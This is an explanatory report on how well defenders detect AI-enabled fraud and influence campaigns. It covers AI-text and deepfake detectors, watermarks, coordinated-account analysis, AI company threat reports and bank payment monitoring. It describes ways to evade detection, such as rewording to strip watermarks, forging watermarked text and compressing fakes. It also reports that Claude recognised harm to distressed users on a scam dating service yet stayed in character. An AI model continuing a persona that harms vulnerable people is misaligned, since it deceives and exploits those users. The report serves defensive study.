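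The classifier then combines the features into a score, and the operator chooses a threshold. A message that scores 0.83 is flagged at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also produces more false positives. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

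When attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one message in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 99% of fraud with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 1,000,000 messages, it catches 990 of the 1,000 fraudulent ones but also flags 9,990 honest ones, so only about 9% of its 10,980 alarms are right. Raising the threshold might cut the false positive rate to 0.01% while still catching 80% of the fraud. About 89% of the alarms would then be right, but 200 fraudulent messages would get through instead of 10.

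### Machine-made or deceptive

A classifier can try to detect whether a machine made a message or whether the message is deceptive. A trafficked worker in a scam compound can type a deceptive message by hand, and an honest shop can use software to write its delivery notices. A detector of machine writing can therefore miss fraud and flag honest messages. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 386,000 malicious phishing emails from 2024 in which AI had written only 4.7%. If that count was right, a perfect detector of machine writing would have missed more than 95% of them. The share has probably risen since, and the count depends on somebody having recognised the AI-written emails.

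Even the first question has a mathematical limit. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that, for any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. TV is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.1, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is only a little better than guessing.

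This limit holds because the texts a detector flags are themselves a set of texts, so the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. At a TV of 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts. Averaging this maximum detection rate over all possible false positive rates gives the formula. The limit applies however intelligent the detector is, so even a defender with a much better model than the attacker's can't exceed it.

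The limit's practical importance depends on whether TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that the larger versions were closer to human web text. The estimates are rough because the researchers had to sort the whole vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation feasible. Modern assistants also go through post-training that gives them a recognisable style, so greater capability need not make their ordinary prose more human. But an attacker can train a model to imitate a particular group of people, or use a second model to reword the first one's output. In the same study, repeated rewording cut the share of machine texts that one trained detector caught from 100% to 60%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

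### Many messages from one source

In reply to this result, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the limit for a single text but points out that defenders often have more than one. A social media account may have hundreds of posts. If they all come from the same source, small statistical differences add up, and the best possible AUROC approaches 1.

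Suppose human and machine messages differ only in how often they contain a particular phrase, which appears in 50% of human messages and 60% of machine messages. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and a single message provides almost no evidence of whether a human or a machine wrote it. In 100 messages from one account, a human would use the phrase about 50 times and a machine about 60, so a cut-off of 55 would misjudge about 16% of accounts. With 400 messages, the expected counts are 200 and 240, and a cut-off of 220 would misjudge about 2%.

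Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of messages needed to detect machine writing grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine writing. Halving that distance quadruples the number of messages needed. In one experiment, giving a simple word-counting detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Rewording the text reduced another detector's performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped.

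The simplest version of the proof assumes that the messages are independent, and a second version shows that related messages provide less evidence. The attacker also has some control over how many messages the defender sees. A phishing email is a single sample, and a propagandist can spread posts over many new accounts. A romance scam produces hundreds of messages from one source, but if the conversation is end-to-end encrypted, only software on the target's phone can read them.

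### When honest people write with AI

Collecting more messages makes it easier to recognise AI writing, but recognising it becomes less useful as more honest people write with AI. Suppose one message in 1,000 is fraudulent, criminals use AI for 90% of their messages, and a detector identifies AI writing without error. If 1% of honest messages are AI-written, about one flagged message in 12 is fraudulent. If 40% are, the figure falls to one in 445. Blocking flagged messages would then block 40% of honest messages, including those from people who use AI to write in a second language.

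Knowing whether a voice or face is machine-made is more informative, at least when someone claims to be a particular person. Few people have an honest reason to phone their parents in a synthetic copy of their own voice. Some do, such as people who have lost the ability to speak, but a request for money in a cloned voice is much better evidence of fraud than a polished email.

### Voice and video detectors outside the laboratory

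Researchers usually test detectors on fakes similar to those used to train them, so the results overstate how well the detectors would work against an attacker with a new generator. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee et al., 2025) instead tested detectors on audio, video and images that social media users and journalists had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. The AUROC of freely available detectors fell by an average of 48% for audio, 50% for video and 45% for images, compared with their makers' own tests.

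Later work found similar drops. The detector in *AuViRe* (2025), which compares speech with the moving face, is nearly perfect on academic videos but much weaker on ones from social media. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and similar events and had them generate the rest. They ran seven established detectors on the resulting 16,056 clips.

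| Test | Detector | AUROC on established benchmark | AUROC on newer or real-world material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | AASIST (voices) | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Chandra and colleagues | GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Chandra and colleagues | NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| *AuViRe* | AuViRe (video with speech) | 0.999 | 0.755 |
| Liang and colleagues | Average of seven (video) | 0.84 | 0.55 for open-source generators, 0.49 for commercial ones |

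Commercial detectors did better on the 2024 collection, but the best reached only 89% accuracy on audio, 82% on images and 78% on video. The audio figure may be too high, because when Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Chandra and colleagues also retrained the free detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best audio detector then reached 86% accuracy and the best video detector 75%, close to the commercial products. They suggest that commercial detectors lead mainly because they have better training data. If so, a defender's recovery time depends less on its general AI capability than on how soon it obtains examples of each new kind of fake. Retraining on fakes from 2024 shows that a detector can catch up with known generators, but it doesn't show how well the detector would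 recognise fakes from a new one.

Voice detectors that nobody has updated still do badly. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight ready-made detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent generators. The best had an equal error rate of 29%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it missed 29% of fakes and wrongly flagged 29% of real recordings. Five of the eight were close to or worse than guessing. Compressing the fake recordings as MP3s raised the best detector's error rate from 27% to 48%.

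Newer voice generators aren't always harder to detect, though. In *RVCBench* (2026), one detector's equal error rate ranged from 0% to 57% depending on which program produced the voice. The paper includes two versions of some programs, and what seems to be the later version was often easier to detect. Detection depends on whether a generator leaves traces that the detector has learned to recognise, and a more convincing voice may still contain them.

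The best commercial voice detectors perform much better. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* uses 4,524 short English clips, half of them fake, and Podonos keeps the correct answers secret. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026), a report by the winning company, only two of eight systems exceeded 95% accuracy in May 2026. By late October, 13 of 28 did, and the leader misclassified three clips, an accuracy of 99.93%. Nine of the 11 freely downloadable detectors scored between 48% and 63%, but one reached 96%.

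This is good evidence that defenders can catch up with a given set of voice generators within months, but weaker evidence that they are keeping pace, because the clips stayed the same from May to October while the detectors improved. The genuine voices also come from public collections, which developers may have used for training, so a detector could do well partly by recognising the collection. The clips are clean and last about five seconds on average. Podonos has prepared versions that sound like telephone calls, but it had published no results for them by the October release.

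Suppose the results did carry over to a bank's telephone line, where one call in 1,000 used a cloned voice. The leading system wrongly flags 0.1% of real voices, so about half of its alarms would be correct. The product in 13th place wrongly flags 6.2% of real voices and misses 3.7% of fakes, so about one in 65 of its alarms would be correct. A bank could use the leading system to decide which callers need further checks, but the 13th-place product would send so many honest customers to those checks that staff might learn to ignore its alarms.

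The results for video are worse. With thresholds set to flag 5% of real clips, the seven detectors tested by Liang and colleagues caught an average of 3% to 7% of the fakes, depending on the generator, which is about as many as random flagging would catch. General-purpose models were not much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 63% across real and fake clips when asked for a simple verdict, and a version of Qwen with 122 billion parameters did no better than one with 27 billion. Liang and colleagues also simulated the effect of reposting a video. Models trained specifically to find generated video caught 46% of the fakes before this treatment and 1.4% after it.

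These were silent clips of public events, so they are more relevant to propaganda than to a fake video call from a company director. For still images, *VendorBench-100* (2026) found that commercial services did best on average, followed by general-purpose models that can interpret images, and then most free detectors. It used only 100 images, all chosen to be difficult, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

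People targeted by fraud can't easily spot the fakes that software misses. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged recordings from 138 voice generators and recognised only 61% to 66% of the fakes made with the most convincing kinds of generator. In the video test, people identified 69% of clips from open-source generators but 53% of those from commercial ones. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, whereas someone who gets a call from what sounds like a frightened relative usually isn't expecting one.

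### Language models as judges of scams

A language model can address the second question directly by reading a message and judging whether it is a scam. Qu and colleagues cite reports of up to 99% accuracy for phishing detectors based on language models, but add that such detectors often struggle with real-world mail. If a detector with 99% accuracy misjudges 1% of honest messages and 1% of fraudulent ones, it matches the detector in the earlier example, where 91% of alarms were false.

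The detection tool EmailKnight combines technical checks on the sender with a search for manipulative phrases. It flagged every kind of phishing in a test on several hundred AI-generated emails. Two existing tools missed most of the warning signs. However, the same team designed EmailKnight and the emails, and no attacker had a chance to adapt. Neither result measures how well the strongest current models would recognise scams in ordinary mail.

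Better models should still help where the evidence is in the text but takes some understanding to find. The content filters that missed romance scams examined one message at a time. A model that reads a whole conversation could detect that a new friend has avoided every video call and has begun to mention an investment. It might also detect that an invoice doesn't match the work a supplier described earlier. But an attacker can write messages that deceive the model as well as the person.

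Some deception leaves no evidence in the text. "Our bank details have changed, please use the account below" may be an honest request from a supplier or an identically worded attempt at theft. The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved holds for any two sources of text, so it also applies to telling honest messages from fraudulent ones. If a criminal copies a genuine letter and changes only the account number, the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fraudulent letters is close to zero for anyone who doesn't know which account is right. A more intelligent reader can't recover information that the letter doesn't contain, but a simple program with a list of the supplier's known accounts could detect the change immediately.

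### Watermarks and provenance labels

The maker of a model can put a deliberate trace into everything the model produces, so that detection need not rely on accidental ones. In a common watermarking method for text, a secret rule uses each word to divide the possible next words into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green ones. (Strictly, the rule works on tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If the lists are equally long, a 200-word human text will have 100 green words, give or take 7. A text of that length with 140 green words almost certainly came from the watermarked model, though a reader would notice nothing unusual. Watermarking makes machine writing differ more from human writing, so the detectability limit becomes much less restrictive.

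Sadasivan and colleagues report that this method can catch 99.8% of watermarked text with 1% false positives if the writer hasn't tampered with the watermark. When they repeatedly reworded watermarked passages with another model, the share caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at the same false positive rate. Human raters judged that about 70% of the reworded passages preserved the content well. The researchers also learned enough about the hidden rule from the model's answers to write text that the detector wrongly attributed to the model. Someone could use this technique to frame an innocent writer or embarrass the model's maker.

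Watermarks work against misuse only if every capable model adds them. Instead of removing a watermark, any attacker can run an open-weight model that doesn't add one. Such models are only months behind the best, so the attacker loses little quality. Watermarks are therefore most useful against careless users of mainstream services. A company can also keep a database of everything its model has written and search it for matches, but this misses text from other models, and storing customers' conversations creates a privacy problem.

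Provenance labels help honest senders show where their material came from. Under C2PA, an industry standard, a camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of a file's origin and later changes. A valid signature is good evidence of which device or organisation signed the file, but it doesn't show that the content is true. A missing label is only weak evidence of deception until almost all honest senders use labels. If 30% of honest videos had labels and no deceptive ones did, a missing label would multiply the odds of deception by only 1.4. If 99% of honest videos had them, the factor would be 100.

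Email already has a similar safeguard. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let the receiving server check whether a message comes from the domain it names, such as a bank's web address. They make that address harder to forge, whatever model wrote the message. They don't stop a criminal from registering a lookalike address or taking over a real account, because those messages do come from the domain they name and so pass the checks.

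*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites a finding by NIST, the American standards agency, that people trust authentic content less when its label is incomplete or appears falsified than when it has no label. An attacker could therefore discredit genuine material by damaging its labels, without producing a convincing fake.

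## Recognising coordinated accounts and influence campaigns

A platform can examine the accounts behind messages as well as the messages themselves. It may find, for example, that a thousand accounts with harmless opinions all post from the same few phones. Platforms call it coordinated inauthentic behaviour when groups of accounts work together under false identities to mislead people. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company removes such groups for the deception and coordination, whatever they post. It can therefore act against a network whose posts are all true, without deciding which political opinions are allowed.

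### Traces that accounts share

Only the platform can see some evidence of coordination, such as the device and internet address behind each login, the age of each account and what its owner entered at registration. Other evidence is public, such as posts that appear at the same moment, repeat the same links or use similar wording, and accounts that mainly follow and amplify one another.

*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) treats a lack of individuality across accounts as the sign of coordination, because honest users normally do something that sets them apart. Analysts therefore compare accounts instead of inspecting them one at a time. They first build a network linking each account to its actions, such as posting a particular web address. They then connect accounts that share unusually many actions and look for tight clusters.

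Suppose 10,000 accounts each post 10 links, picked at random from 5,000. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of accounts, about 34 would share three links by chance, and there is about an 8% chance that at least one pair would share four. A group of 50 accounts that all posted the same four links would produce 1,225 pairs that share four.

Real people don't choose links at random. Thousands share the same front-page story, and members of a party or fans of a band copy one another. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cautions that coordination is not always manipulation. Analysts therefore need a second kind of evidence, preferably one that enthusiasm can't explain. For example, three hundred accounts posting the same slogan within an hour could belong to people at a rally, but not if all the posts come from the same three phones.

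Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and pages. The operators filled large groups with AI-generated religious and celebrity images, then told people who responded that they had won a prize and had to pay to release it. Most users had little reason to report the posts, which looked like ordinary clutter. Two kinds of evidence exposed the network. The posts contained coded strings, apparently for tracking campaigns, and a small number of devices ran a disproportionate number of the accounts.

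Another network had posted almost nothing. Someone had mass-produced about 575,000 accounts, mostly in Pakistan, probably to let them age before using or selling them. The software had generated unpronounceable Hindi names, which Meta compares to calling someone "SSSSS KKKKK". These names and clues from registration exposed the accounts as fake. Any current language model could generate plausible Hindi names, so that clue probably won't stay useful.

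Defenders can also use language models to help analyse networks. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a system for finding fake reviews. It uses a language model to turn each review's text into numbers, then analyses those numbers together with the graph of connections between reviews. A campaign that only varies its wording does not change those connections.

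### Seventy newsrooms with one owner

On 11 September 2025, apparently independent local news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, all within three minutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this as the sign of coordination in an operation that turned out to span about 70 sites.

The sites had different names, languages and politics, but they all ran behind a single hosting deployment, which let investigators tie them to one operator. The domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each outlet had a matching account on X, and about 250 other accounts commented on and spread the articles. Most of those accounts were created in June and July 2025, the same period as the sites, and many had AI-generated profile photos. The journalists named on the articles didn't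 exist.

Anthropic could see an account on its own service asking Claude to write articles or slant real ones for different audiences, always in the same format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links. It traced the account to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that apparently changed its political position to suit its clients. Anthropic banned the account and the organisation, built detectors for the same patterns of use, and published a sample of the sites so that other companies could act on them. Its report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so at least 11 weeks passed between the simultaneous articles and the ban.

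The ban took away the operation's writing tool, but its websites and X accounts were on other companies' services. The operator could have hidden the first clue by adding a random delay between articles, which takes no intelligence. Hiding the shared hosting would have taken more work, because the 70 sites would have needed separate accounts, payments and upkeep.

### What a swarm can and can't hide

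Before generative AI, a large network of coordinated accounts needed either many workers, because each could maintain only a few convincing personas, or scripts that posted the same text on a fixed schedule. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, that AI removes both constraints.

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories, which pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. A swarm could use local slang, post at irregular hours and test many versions of a message to see which spreads. Most detection looks for accounts too similar to be independent, so Schroeder and colleagues expect this variety to defeat the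 older methods. They stress the danger of false consensus most, because people give weight to what their peers seem to think, and a thousand apparently separate voices influence them far more than one person repeating the same message.

The article argues about where the technology is heading and does not test a detector. Simulations give its argument some support. *TeleTwin* (2026), which builds an artificial version of Telegram for testing detectors, cites an earlier simulation, BotSim, in which bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against accounts run by language models. Voice detectors have the same weakness with new generators, and retraining might fix some of it. BotSim tested detectors that judge each account separately, so its results provide less evidence about methods that compare accounts.

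*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* cites a result in which autonomous AI agents reproduced the coordination patterns of real campaigns without human direction. This is more encouraging for defenders than it sounds, because existing detectors could catch agents that follow those patterns, at least until someone instructs the agents to avoid them. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), coordinated agents quickly shifted the beliefs of a simulated population, but real people may be much harder to persuade.

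A swarm still needs accounts, however well its agents write. Anthropic disrupted a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, whose operators ran about 1,000 fake X accounts. They had to "warm up" each account with normal activity and keep changing its internet address and cookies. An Iranian network in Meta's report used proxy addresses and clean devices to keep its accounts from being linked, but Meta still found it. A better language model doesn't change a platform's record of which device logged in, though a very capable agent might be more careful about leaving that record.

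A swarm also needs an audience, and fake accounts that follow one another only form a cluster with few ties to anyone else. Attracting real followers takes time or money. One network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, bought patriotic but non-political advertisements to attract readers in Africa, then started showing them political posts. It spent about $21,400 and its pages had about 184,200 followers, which works out to 12 cents per follower if the advertisements brought in all of them.

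Finally, coordinated accounts can't give up their common aim, but that aim is weak evidence of coordination on its own. Suppose ordinary accounts praise a certain minister in 2% of their posts and a swarm's accounts do so in 6%. In 50 posts from one account, that is one post against three, a difference that could easily be chance. In 10,000 posts from 200 accounts, it is about 200 against 600, which is far beyond chance. But the platform has to know which 200 accounts to group together, and the minister's real supporters would produce the same figures. A shared aim can strengthen a case that began with shared devices or registration dates, but used alone it would also flag political parties.

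Real influence operations so far fall well short of a swarm of autonomous AI agents. Meta had not yet seen criminals or propagandists use such agents extensively at scale. It did identify generative AI in every influence network it reported, including an Israeli commercial operation whose fake accounts automatically wrote comments suited to each post. Meta found them all through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis, and it describes the defenders' advantage as real but not permanent.

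Attackers also adapt without AI. Meta's systems usually block advertisements from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, before anyone sees them. In late January 2026 the campaign went silent for more than a month, then returned to target Hungary's election, while the organisations behind it set up smaller campaigns with different tactics. In fraud, user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80% as detection improved, and scammers began posing as local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities a target can't easily check.

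### The view from inside the AI companies

Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces an example from OpenAI's February 2026 report in which the text of six posts on X matched a single batch of comments that one ChatGPT account had generated. The posts came from six different accounts, so they looked like the views of six people. The AI company can see the common source before the posts go up, whereas the social platform has to infer it afterwards.

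Operators also reveal information about their campaigns to AI companies when they use chatbots for routine work. The user behind one Chinese operation asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help polishing work reports, which revealed the operation's security precautions, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports about a much wider set of operations.

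Of the nine influence operations in the September 2026 report, Anthropic found seven through its own detection and investigations. It found the other two after tips, one from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner and the other from OpenAI. The company can't follow an operation once its material leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources and other platforms to judge its reach. Like OpenAI, it uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, up to Category Six. It rated one operation in Category One, three in Two, three in Three and one in Four, and did not rate the ninth.

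The Category Four operation was a Russian-run effort in the Central African Republic whose material aired daily on an FM radio station. The unrated operation supplied Russian state media. Both had an audience because broadcasters carried their material. Most of the other material drew little or no genuine engagement.

Two companies reported on the same operation in August 2026, which allows a rare comparison. Russian operators had created the "International Burke Institute", a fake think tank with an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI traced AI-generated social media posts promoting the institute to its website, where 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies of other people's work. This plagiarism, rather than AI, gave the institute most of its appearance of authority.

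| Operation | Reported by | Signs of reach |
|---|---|---|
| French agency's 70 news sites | Anthropic | At least 8,913 articles, mostly with little engagement; Category Two |
| Kenyan political posts, written in batches of 50 | Anthropic | No evidence of reaching real people; Category One |
| French and Spanish network, aimed mainly at Africa | Meta | 184,200 followers of its Facebook pages and 5,400 on Instagram; $21,400 in advertising |
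| Israeli commercial network | Meta | 32,500 followers of its Facebook pages and 248,000 on Instagram; $100 in advertising |
| Russian pages aimed at Hungary | Meta | 15,200 followers; $1,400 in advertising |
| Burke Institute | Meta | 200 followers of its Facebook pages and 200 on Instagram; $6,400 in advertising |
| Burke Institute | OpenAI | Few views for typical posts; associated Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each; low Category Three |

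On Meta's platforms alone, the Burke operation looks like a waste of money, at about $16 of advertising per follower. It looks less wasteful when its Telegram channels are included. Follower counts are a poor guide to influence, since they include people who never see a post and may include fake accounts. The Israeli network existed partly to inflate its own engagement.

AI can hold conversations with many people when a business supplies the audience. In one fraud case, Anthropic found a Chinese studio running more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who paid for credits to keep chatting. Workers in the scam compounds had described AI as a writing aid, but here the software chatted on its own, and people handled the video calls and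 social media follows that it couldn't.

The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible within a single conversation. In a few sampled exchanges, including some with users who were seriously ill or distressed, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

### Operations that nobody counts

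Reports like these can include only the networks that somebody caught. Every network in them left behavioural traces, but this is weak evidence that all networks do, because a network that left none would not be in the report. Operators who use commercial AI services can also hide. In a May 2026 report, Google describes tools that pool many AI service accounts behind a single relay, which can mask the pattern of any one user. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for livestreams.

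Google had seen influence operators use AI for research, drafting and translation, but had not found the resulting material in circulation or seen any breakthrough in what they could do. Operators could still have posted the material undetected, since they can reword it or have another company's model do so. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages, so each company sees only part of the operation.

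If AI companies searched independently, the overlap between their findings would give a rough estimate of the total number of operations. Suppose one company finds 10 operations and another finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second company has found 40% of the first one's operations, so its 8 might be 40% of all operations, for a total of 20. In practice, companies pass one another tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. More importantly, an operation that uses only open-weight models on its own computers can't appear on either list, because no AI company sees its prompts. Social platforms can still see the accounts that post its output.

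### No payment to count

The success of an influence campaign is hard to observe because it depends on what people privately believe or how they vote in a secret ballot. Views and followers measure only the early steps towards that outcome, and there is no equivalent of the payment that marks a successful fraud.

The best-known attempt to measure such a campaign was of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues cite an analysis in which 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They see this as a sign of the limits of human-run campaigns, which AI might overcome. The result is at least as good a reason to doubt that a large volume of posts has a large effect.

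A finding of "no detectable effect" also doesn't rule out an effect that matters. On an evenly divided question, two polls would each need about 157,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a percentage point. Among 10 million voters, half a point is 50,000 votes. Even polls of that size would show only that opinion had moved, not whether the campaign or something else, such as the economy, had moved it.

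Some campaigns may have goals other than winning votes or readers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, publishes mainly for the web crawlers that gather AI training data. If so, low traffic doesn't mean the network is failing. Other operators may welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign makes people suspicious of genuine campaigns.

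The people paying for influence can know just as little about whether it works. The Malaysian platform's dashboard had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The dashboard also recorded views and likes in the millions for a senior official, but a client could not have learned from these figures whether any voter had changed their mind.

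## Payment monitoring and what national fraud figures show

Unlike propaganda, fraud requires money to move from the target's account to one the criminal controls, however the deception began. Banks record these transfers, so they can catch fraud without reading any messages. National fraud figures also come from these records, and they are the best available test of whether defenders are keeping pace.

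### How a bank scores a payment

In transaction monitoring, software gives each payment a risk score. It compares the amount with what the customer usually pays, checks whether the customer has paid this recipient before, and notes the device, location and time of day. It also considers how new the receiving account is, who else has paid it and how quickly money leaves it. The bank lets low-scoring payments through and blocks or questions the rest.

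Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. If 90% of fraudulent payments and 5% of honest ones go to a new recipient, a new recipient multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. If 30% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones nearly empty the account, a payment that does so multiplies the odds by another 30. Assuming the two signals are independent, a payment with both has about a 5% probability of being fraudulent, and a bank that blocked every such payment would be wrong about 19 times out of 20. Suppose the bank also learns that the receiving account opened last week and has taken money from several strangers today, which is true of 20% of fraudulent payments and 0.1% of honest ones. That multiplies the odds by another 200 and raises the probability of fraud to about 92%.

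None of these signals depends on what the criminal wrote. A better language model can make the story more convincing, but it doesn't hide the fact that the receiving account is a week old.

Persuasion can still make payments look normal to the sender's bank. In authorised fraud the real customer makes the payment, and the scammer can ask for small sums first so that later payments seem less unusual. British romance scams in 2025 averaged 9.7 payments per case, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses figures from the country's banks and card companies. A customer who trusts the scammer may also lie to the bank about what a payment is for.

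Criminals have less control over the receiving side. They need a steady supply of accounts to collect money from many victims and move it on before anyone freezes it. Many of these accounts belong to money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. AI can help criminals open new accounts. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection to banks, warns in a foreword to the report that criminals use synthetic identities and deepfakes to get past identity checks. In these checks the attacker has to deceive a machine instead of a customer, and the quality of the fake may matter a lot.

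### What banks could see together

If stolen money passes through five accounts at five banks, each bank sees one payment in and one payment out. The operator of the payment system that connects the banks can see the whole chain, but knows much less about the people involved. *Project Hertha*, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Bank of England and published in June 2025, tested how much each view adds to the other.

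No real data set covers many banks and marks which accounts are criminal, so the project generated a synthetic one, with 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks and 308 million transactions over a year. The researchers added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, such as sending money from one account to many or moving it in a circle. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit. The researchers trained detection models on seven of the ten types, using the first nine months of data, and tested how well they found criminal accounts in the last three months, including accounts in schemes of the other three types.

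| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores | Reported improvement on banks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | 52% | 48% | 57% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar types | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The improvements are relative, so the 12% in the last row is a rise of about five percentage points. Every model flagged 1% of accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of them illicit, the banks alone would flag 1,000, of which about 440 would be illicit. With the payment system's help, about 490 of the 1,000 flagged accounts would be illicit, so about 50 fewer honest customers would face an investigation.

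The gains were mainly in detecting schemes spread over many accounts at different banks. Detection accuracy doubled for some of these. Network data helped much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash, since cash transactions don't appear in payment system data.

BIS also compared types of model. A newer deep-learning model hardly improved on standard machine learning for familiar schemes, but on unfamiliar ones it raised the payment system's score for average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.10 to 0.23. Labelled examples made a bigger difference. Models trained on confirmed cases found 31% of the accounts in unfamiliar schemes. Models that looked for anything unusual found 5%, and more than nine in ten of their alarms were false. As with voice detectors, how quickly a defender recovers from a new tactic seems to depend heavily on how soon it gets confirmed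 examples.

The absolute detection rates would probably be lower in real use. Experts designed the laundering schemes, so the models were tested on patterns that experts could already describe, and the simulated criminals never reacted to being caught. The data also left out business accounts. The comparison between working alone and working together is more reliable, since both sides share these faults.

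The project set aside the legal obstacles to sharing data. British and European data-protection law allows banks to share personal data to prevent fraud, but only as much as the purpose requires. A mistaken warning that reaches every bank can leave an honest person without an account anywhere. Banks also have to avoid tipping off a suspect. Competition discourages sharing too, because a bank's confirmed cases reveal where its controls are weak, and a bank that has spent heavily on detection would be giving its rivals the benefit for free.

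UK Finance reports that its members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, with associated savings of £4.9 million, or about £5 a record. The bigger gap in sharing may be between industries, because 66% of authorised fraud cases began online and 17% began by phone or text message. In one trial, a major platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements when it used the banks' intelligence.

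### Seventy pence in the pound

Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, quoted by UK Finance (2026), said that banks "are winning the fight against traditional fraud" while criminals have turned to manipulating people. If he is right, defenders are doing better against fraud where a machine makes the decision, but they are losing ground on fraud that depends on persuading someone. In Britain in 2025, unauthorised losses fell 5% to £703.4 million while authorised losses rose 19% to £576.4 million, which seems to fit his account.

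For unauthorised fraud, banks also report how much they stopped. Adding that to the amount stolen gives the total attempted, so we can calculate what share of it criminals got, a figure usually missing from fraud statistics.

| Year | Unauthorised, stopped (£m) | Unauthorised, lost (£m) | Unauthorised, attempted (£m) | Share stopped | Authorised, lost (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,616 | 784 | 2,400 | 67% | 421 |
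| 2021 | 1,365 | 730 | 2,096 | 65% | 583 |
| 2022 | 1,168 | 727 | 1,895 | 62% | 485 |
| 2023 | 1,252 | 709 | 1,961 | 64% | 460 |
| 2024 | 1,510 | 744 | 2,254 | 67% | 484 |
| 2025 | 1,681 | 703 | 2,384 | 70% | 576 |

Between 2022 and 2025, attempted unauthorised fraud rose by 26%, but losses fell by 3%. If banks had stopped only the same share of attempted fraud in 2025 as in 2022, criminals would have taken about £915 million in 2025, over £200 million more than they did. Defenders kept pace on both total losses and the share of attempted fraud that succeeded while generative AI became cheap and common.

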